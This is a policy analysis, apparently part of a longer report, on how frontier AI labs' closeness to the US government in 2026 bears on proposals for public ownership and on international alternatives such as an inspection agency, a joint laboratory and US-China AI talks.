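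### Would serving the military make a difference?

Most of these proposals have little to do with what the military needs. Bernie Sanders wants the public to share the wealth and be able to slow the technology down if necessary, Trump talked about making the public rich, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to save useful products from a market crash. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by the end of February, and Bernie Sanders's bill would still take half of the company. So cooperation with the military does not remove the motive for public ownership, and there is little sign that it created that motive.

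The administration's other deals also suggest that a state with a good contract may still want shares. Early in 2026 the Pentagon invested $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, an established defense contractor, and three months later the company won two of its largest contracts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*, the Pentagon took a stake in the minerals company MP Materials and also promised to buy all of the company's magnets for ten years above a minimum price. In both cases the government became both a customer and an owner of a willing supplier. However, these companies needed money to expand production, whereas the frontier labs can raise far more from private investors than the Pentagon has offered in any of these deals.

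The American government might take a stake in a lab that ran short of money. It has usually become a shareholder in companies by rescuing them, and a lab whose models run inside military systems would be harder to let fail than one that sells only to consumers. Because officials could not quickly replace the lab, they might first arrange loans or a sale to a rival. But a rescue is still the clearest way military work could make nationalization more likely, and it could happen even if no one in government had wanted to own the lab beforehand.

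### Why OpenAI would offer its own shares

OpenAI may have offered to give away a stake worth tens of billions of dollars to avoid losing a much larger one. The proposal surfaced a month after Sanders had asked for ten times as much, and the Financial Times described it as an attempt to defuse political pressure. If every citizen received a dividend from AI, a politician who called for half of the company would have a harder time arguing that the public got nothing.

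A small donation of shares is unlikely to satisfy someone who has lost a job to AI. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI and paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year, as Sanders's fund would, each American would get about $6 a year. If every company covered by his bill gave 5 percent, the payment would be around $100. A small donation would also do nothing for people whose main complaint is that a few executives make all the decisions.

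On the opposite reading, the donation would make state ownership normal. Congress or the White House would need to set up a fund, hire people to run it and decide how to value the shares. The next president could then ask for 10 percent without defending the principle of state ownership. The Washington Examiner makes this point about Trump's existing portfolio, warning that a future Democratic administration can use the precedents and the stakes it inherits. The Cato figures partly support this reading, since one deal did lead to stakes in many companies, but they do not show a small stake in any of them growing into control.

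Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suggest a more commercial motive. They think AI companies expect to get back more than they give, because a government that owns shares in them will adopt policies that protect its investment. The plan to have every lab contribute fits this explanation quite well, since OpenAI would gain a friendlier government and its rivals would bear the same cost.

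The timing suggests that the offer was not only a response to Sanders. If the talks had lasted more than a year by June 2026, they began well before his bill and probably before the Intel deal. OpenAI may have started because it sincerely believed in sharing the gains, or because it hoped for official favor, and then found the idea more urgent when Sanders asked for half. The terms of an eventual deal would be better evidence than stated motives. A law that capped the public share at 5 percent would help OpenAI avoid a larger claim, while a fund with the right to acquire more, like the government's warrant in Intel, would make a larger claim easier.

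### What a small stake without votes would change

On paper, a passive 5 percent stake would barely change who controls a lab. The state would gain no say over military use or model releases and no new information about training. If the state had owned such a stake in Anthropic in February 2026, the company could still have refused the Pentagon's terms, and officials could still have punished it for refusing.

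Shares without votes can affect how a government treats other companies. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked the White House for a tariff exemption in August 2025, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Apple's chips made in Intel's factories. Lincicome describes similar pressure on Nvidia and SpaceX. The government could already use tariffs to pressure Apple, but the Intel stake gave it a reason to do so for Intel's benefit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* describes the government as acting like an activist investor, with much more influence over companies than its small holdings would suggest.

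If the state owned stakes in only some labs, officials might steer contracts, power supplies or building permits toward them. Lincicome argues that public investment in one company raises its rivals' costs by making them look riskier to lenders. If Anthropic stayed out of the scheme while OpenAI and xAI joined, it could suffer without anyone issuing an order against it. Equal stakes in every lab would avoid this, but would leave each lab little real freedom to refuse.

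Ownership would also complicate decisions about safety. At the March valuation, a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost a government with the proposed stake more than $4 billion. Officials deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model would know that doing so could shrink the public's dividend. The labs might find that conflict of interest useful, and it gives people who want strict oversight good reason to be wary of a donated share.

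## Effects on international and civilian alternatives

A government that depends on the labs for defense, or profits from them, may be a poor choice to oversee them. People with this concern have proposed that other countries or the public share control of advanced AI. Critics of accommodation say it weakens those proposals. They can mean that close ties might make an international system harder to run, for example because foreign inspectors can't enter a data center that handles military secrets. They can also mean that the labs' talk of a race with China might have made governments lose interest in such a system. The first claim rests mainly on reasoning about how inspection works. The order of events offers a partial test of the second.

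### Four alternatives

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites around the world. The agency would write common safety standards, check that companies follow them and help more countries benefit from AI. Its staff would begin by comparing what companies publish with what government testers find, and might later monitor chips remotely and visit data centers. Belfield thinks this could work because training a frontier model takes so much hardware and power that it is hard to hide. Under a companion agreement, countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.

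Supporters of a joint international laboratory to build AI often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics center that European governments created when particle accelerators became too expensive for any one of them. Belfield doubts that the United States and China could share such a laboratory because, unlike CERN's work, frontier models have many military uses. Belfield instead explores a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, organized somewhat like the program that built the F-35 fighter.

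Public institutions can also train their own civilian models. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model that anyone can download. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest a public takeover of failed labs to achieve a similar result.

| Alternative | What it needs from labs | What it needs from governments |
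|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Access to data centers, training records and models | Common standards, and penalties for breaking them |
| Joint international laboratory | Researchers and methods, and perhaps an end to private frontier training | Pooled money, and enough trust to share the results |
| Allied partnership | Willing participation, in return for a share of the profits | Shared funding, chips and energy, and tight security |
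| Public civilian models | Little, though the labs compete for the same chips and staff | Steady funding for computers and salaries |

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the main theoretical argument for choosing an international agreement over a national project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions of those who want a race: that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

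One danger is war. ASI that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons would threaten that rival's survival, so the rival might attack the data centers before the ASI was finished. Secrecy would not help much, because a project this large is hard to hide. Good security against spies could even increase the danger, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the model has more reason to attack.

The winner might also lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive lead requires very sudden progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if the ASI could be controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, and they could use it to end the democracy that the project was meant to protect from China.

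The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would most like everyone to hold back but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, so even weak inspections could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

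But that result depends heavily on the payoffs. If ASI gives a decisive advantage, being left behind should be a disaster. Suppose being left behind is worth −10 and racing alone is worth 9. Restraint is then better only if p is above 11/12, or about 92 percent, which would take very good inspections. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a state should not value racing alone so highly if doing so might start a war or lead it to lose control of its own ASI. Their argument is therefore most persuasive to officials who already fear those outcomes.

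Critics of accommodation can also draw their most concrete mechanism from Katzke and Futerman's account of inspection. Research on arms control suggests that treaties work best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not widely integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise inspections reveal either too little to build trust or so much that they expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project could meet both conditions, and suggest keeping its training computers away from those that run military AI.

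American labs are making it harder to separate civilian from military AI by adapting their commercial models for classified networks. The more military work a company does, the more reason the Pentagon has to keep foreign inspectors out of the company. Engineers could solve part of this problem, since classified versions already run in secure environments, and a treaty could require companies to train new models outside them. But defense officials would have to agree, and they may be reluctant if they expect to use the next model.

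Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle to international coordination than inspection methods. Barnett and Scher also favor coordination, though they argue for it differently. They rate the risks of war and loss of control as high under an American national project and low under an internationally coordinated halt, but admit that a halt would be difficult to put in place.

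### How willing companies could help

Belfield's proposed allied partnership counts against the critics' argument because it depends on companies that already work well with the state. The companies would bring expertise and private investment, while the government would secure land, permits and energy and protect them from spies. Belfield expects companies to participate grudgingly if forced, and thinks nationalization very unlikely because of the cost and the legal obstacles.

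Allies would add money and resources that Washington lacks. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Allies might also make the project less frightening to China, because a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack while keeping so many partners informed. The project would have to tell its members when a training run was starting and how large it was, and could pass some of that information to Beijing. Belfield's last stage is an agreement with adversaries, so the partnership is meant to lead toward international control.

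Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. The national project ranks last on avoiding hostility, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. These rankings are one researcher's judgment, and Beijing might see a coalition of nearly every country in the chip supply chain as a stronger form of containment. Belfield also expects that the United States would make the final decisions and that allies would have a mostly advisory role.

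Private investors have kept funding the labs since 2024, which has weakened the case. Belfield expected costs to outgrow what most companies could pay, giving them a reason to join.

Allies also have less reason to trust Washington. The June 12 order against Anthropic made no exception for friendly countries. It came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France. The G7 Research Group writes that the shutdown exposed how much the other members depend on the United States. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that the summit produced a compromise under which "trusted partners" would get access to advanced models. Countries or companies would qualify by accepting conditions that Washington approved. That makes allies look more like licensed customers than members of a joint project. The companies had been willing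 enough to work with the government, but it still used its power over one of them without involving its allies.

### What happened to the summits and institutes

When Belfield wrote in September 2024, governments seemed to be taking the first steps toward an inspection agency. They had begun holding regular AI summits, and several had set up institutes to test models. Within a year, the two governments with the most advanced institutes had changed their approach.

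At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration in favor of open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The declaration was nonbinding and set up no inspectors, so the refusals did little direct damage. The US refusal mattered more as a sign that Washington would not lead the next steps.

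Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, and to leave bias and free speech alone. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its voluntary tests, but it also began assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Those duties make CAISI poorly suited to be the basis for an agency that would let foreigners inspect American labs.

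The institutes' international network survived in a more modest form. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they removed "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Belfield hoped that comparing test methods would lead to shared standards, and that is still possible after the change. But the network can't require a company to do anything.

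The United States also gave security agencies a larger role than civilian testers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the June 2 executive order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, got only a consultative role. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch, so it kept some influence.

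A presidential memorandum of June 5 may cause more trouble for any future treaty. It tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A lab that accepted an international restriction Washington had not accepted could lose its government business. The state's terms could therefore directly weaken an international alternative, though no lab has yet tested this.

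International bodies have kept growing without American leadership. Tanner and colleagues describe the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 and open to all 193 member states. The United States took part through a White House adviser. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and wants to base in Shanghai. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit. A UN scientific panel attributes about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 percent to China, so an agency that included neither country would miss most of what it needed to inspect.

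### Money for public models

Small budgets hurt public projects more than anything the labs have said about national security. In January 2023 an American federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data and cost $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot began a year later with help from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Congress did not pass a bill to make the program permanent before its session ended in January 2025. In August 2024 Britain's new government canceled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had never set aside the money. It revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

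The full American proposal would have cost about $430 million a year. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a single frontier training run could cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. Funding on the scale of the American proposal can support academic research and models like Apertus, but it cannot produce a public rival to the best private models. The labs make public projects harder by bidding up chip prices and researchers' salaries, but they would do that even if they had never sold anything to the military.

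### Did the labs turn governments away?

The labs were talking of a race before the retreat from international governance. In 2023 OpenAI's founders and the UN secretary-general both called for a body like the IAEA, as Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* notes. By July 2024 Sam Altman was writing that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one, and in October Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A few months later, the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. In March 2025 the Brunswick Review printed advice from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on winning the AI race.

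The labs' formal requests are harder to fit into this story. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 organizations in urging Congress to make the American safety institute permanent. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan in early 2025, Anthropic asked it to preserve the institute, while OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a point of contact between companies and the federal government. The version that emerged in June looked more like OpenAI's suggestion. Both companies were defending a testing office that could have supported international rules, but their comments also stressed competition with China, which gave officials reasons to put American advantage first.

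Lobbying records add little evidence on whether OpenAI lobbied against an international agency. The company reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, which shows that it was seeking more influence in Washington. But these disclosures list the bills and topics a company lobbied on, not what it argued.

Governments also had their own reasons to retreat from safety rules. American policy changed after Trump took office, and he revoked the previous administration's reporting order in his first week. Vance warned in the Paris speech that large companies may ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors. An official who thinks that way is unlikely to have dropped safety institutions because the labs told him to. The European Union has no comparable military relationship with a frontier lab, yet it also postponed its AI Act's rules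 for high-risk systems by 16 months.

The labs probably made the retreat from global governance easier to defend, because officials could cite the companies' own warnings about China. But the timing fits the election better than anything the labs did, and the new administration would very likely have rejected global governance anyway. Separately, military work inside a lab makes it harder to let foreign inspectors in, regardless of why officials lost interest.

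### How Chinese analysts see the labs

According to Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts believe Washington will not let a company's values override national security. They see the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic and the placement of Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA) as proof. Triolo thinks other developments strengthen this view, such as a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board and executives' comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons. He expects Beijing to interpret the June restriction the same way, rather than mainly as a dispute about safety.

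If Chinese officials believe this, they have reason to doubt any safety standard that an American lab proposes. They may suspect that the standard is meant to hold China back, or that test results will be passed to American intelligence. American analysts make a similar assumption when they treat China's private labs as effectively nationalized. Triolo says he knows of no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. So American labs appear to be closer to their armed forces than Chinese labs are to theirs.

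Triolo is summarizing the views of Chinese analysts, and Chinese leaders may not share them. Beijing has also continued to negotiate with Washington. Anthropic's engineers were helping the state in one of the two incidents, while the other, its dispute with the Pentagon, came from a refusal. If both confirm the same suspicion, a single lab can do little to change it by being more or less cooperative.

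### Did foreign users move to Chinese models?

Triolo also argues that the June restriction could make Chinese open models more attractive abroad. A company that downloads a model's weights can keep using it whatever Washington orders. He gives no usage figures to support this prediction.

Chinese models were already becoming more popular. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers received about 17 percent of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 percent. That was ten months before the restriction, so a further rise in the second half of 2026 would not by itself show that the order had any effect. Many users choose these models because they are cheap and easy to modify. A download also does not prove that anyone is using a model seriously.

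A better test would compare foreign and American customers before and after June 12. Both groups lost access to Fable 5, but only foreigners had reason to fear that a future order would single them out again. If foreign customers moved to Chinese models much faster than American ones, the order would be a likely cause. Anthropic's total revenue kept rising sharply through October, which makes a mass departure unlikely, but there could still have been losses in particular countries. It is plausible but unproven that the restriction drove users to Chinese models.

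### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China nevertheless talked more about AI in 2026 than they had for years. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Triolo says AI was on the agenda mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments published nearly the same text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

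Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, officials had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

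Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

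The promise about human involvement resembles a limit Anthropic had tried to keep in its Pentagon contract. It is weaker, because it covers the start of major operations while Anthropic's limit applied to each attack, and Bessent described no way to check either side's compliance. Nothing suggests that the Anthropic dispute led to the promise, but the administration was willing to discuss a limit with a rival state even though it would not accept one from a supplier.

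These results are close to what Triolo predicted, a channel for managing crises while the competition continues, and fall well short of an inspection agency. They also count against the strongest version of the critics' claim, since two years of closer ties between American labs and the state did not prevent the talks.

### Can a trusted lab bring the government to the table?

Defenders of cooperation can also argue that a lab on good terms with officials can persuade them to accept international rules. OpenAI is the best example. On May 13, hours before Trump's talks with Xi, Lehane said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking CAISI with safety institutes in other countries.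 White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject any worldwide governance of AI.

Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an OpenAI official as saying that Altman sat next to Trump at a working lunch during the G7 summit in June and was the first chief executive to speak. The executives discussed an international forum to set standards for advanced models. The leaders agreed on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common methods of assessment, according to the G7 Research Group. Two weeks later, Altman published an article calling for a forum that could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes. A lab in conflict with its own government might not have been invited to speak for the industry.

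Yet Amodei was at the same lunch, five days after the government forced Anthropic's best models offline. Anthropic may also have done more than OpenAI to start the talks with China, because its announcement about Mythos alarmed officials while the company was still on the Pentagon's blacklist. Information about what a model could do seems to have mattered at least as much as the government's trust in its developer.

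The labs also want different forms of international cooperation. Amodei told the G7 leaders that cooperation on access to models and on chips should exclude China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for an American-led standards body working with "the international democratic community". Both proposals are closer to Belfield's allied partnership than to a global inspection agency. If Beijing already sees the labs as part of the American security system, it will probably see such a standards body the same way.

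Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part and the resulting standards can be enforced. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which hurts them in financial markets. An AI forum could similarly threaten to withhold models or chips, but Washington would have to let an international body influence its export decisions.

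Enforcement is also where OpenAI's good relations with the government have achieved the least. Claims Journal reports that the company wanted a requirement that government researchers evaluate the most advanced models. Neither the June order nor the September accord included one.
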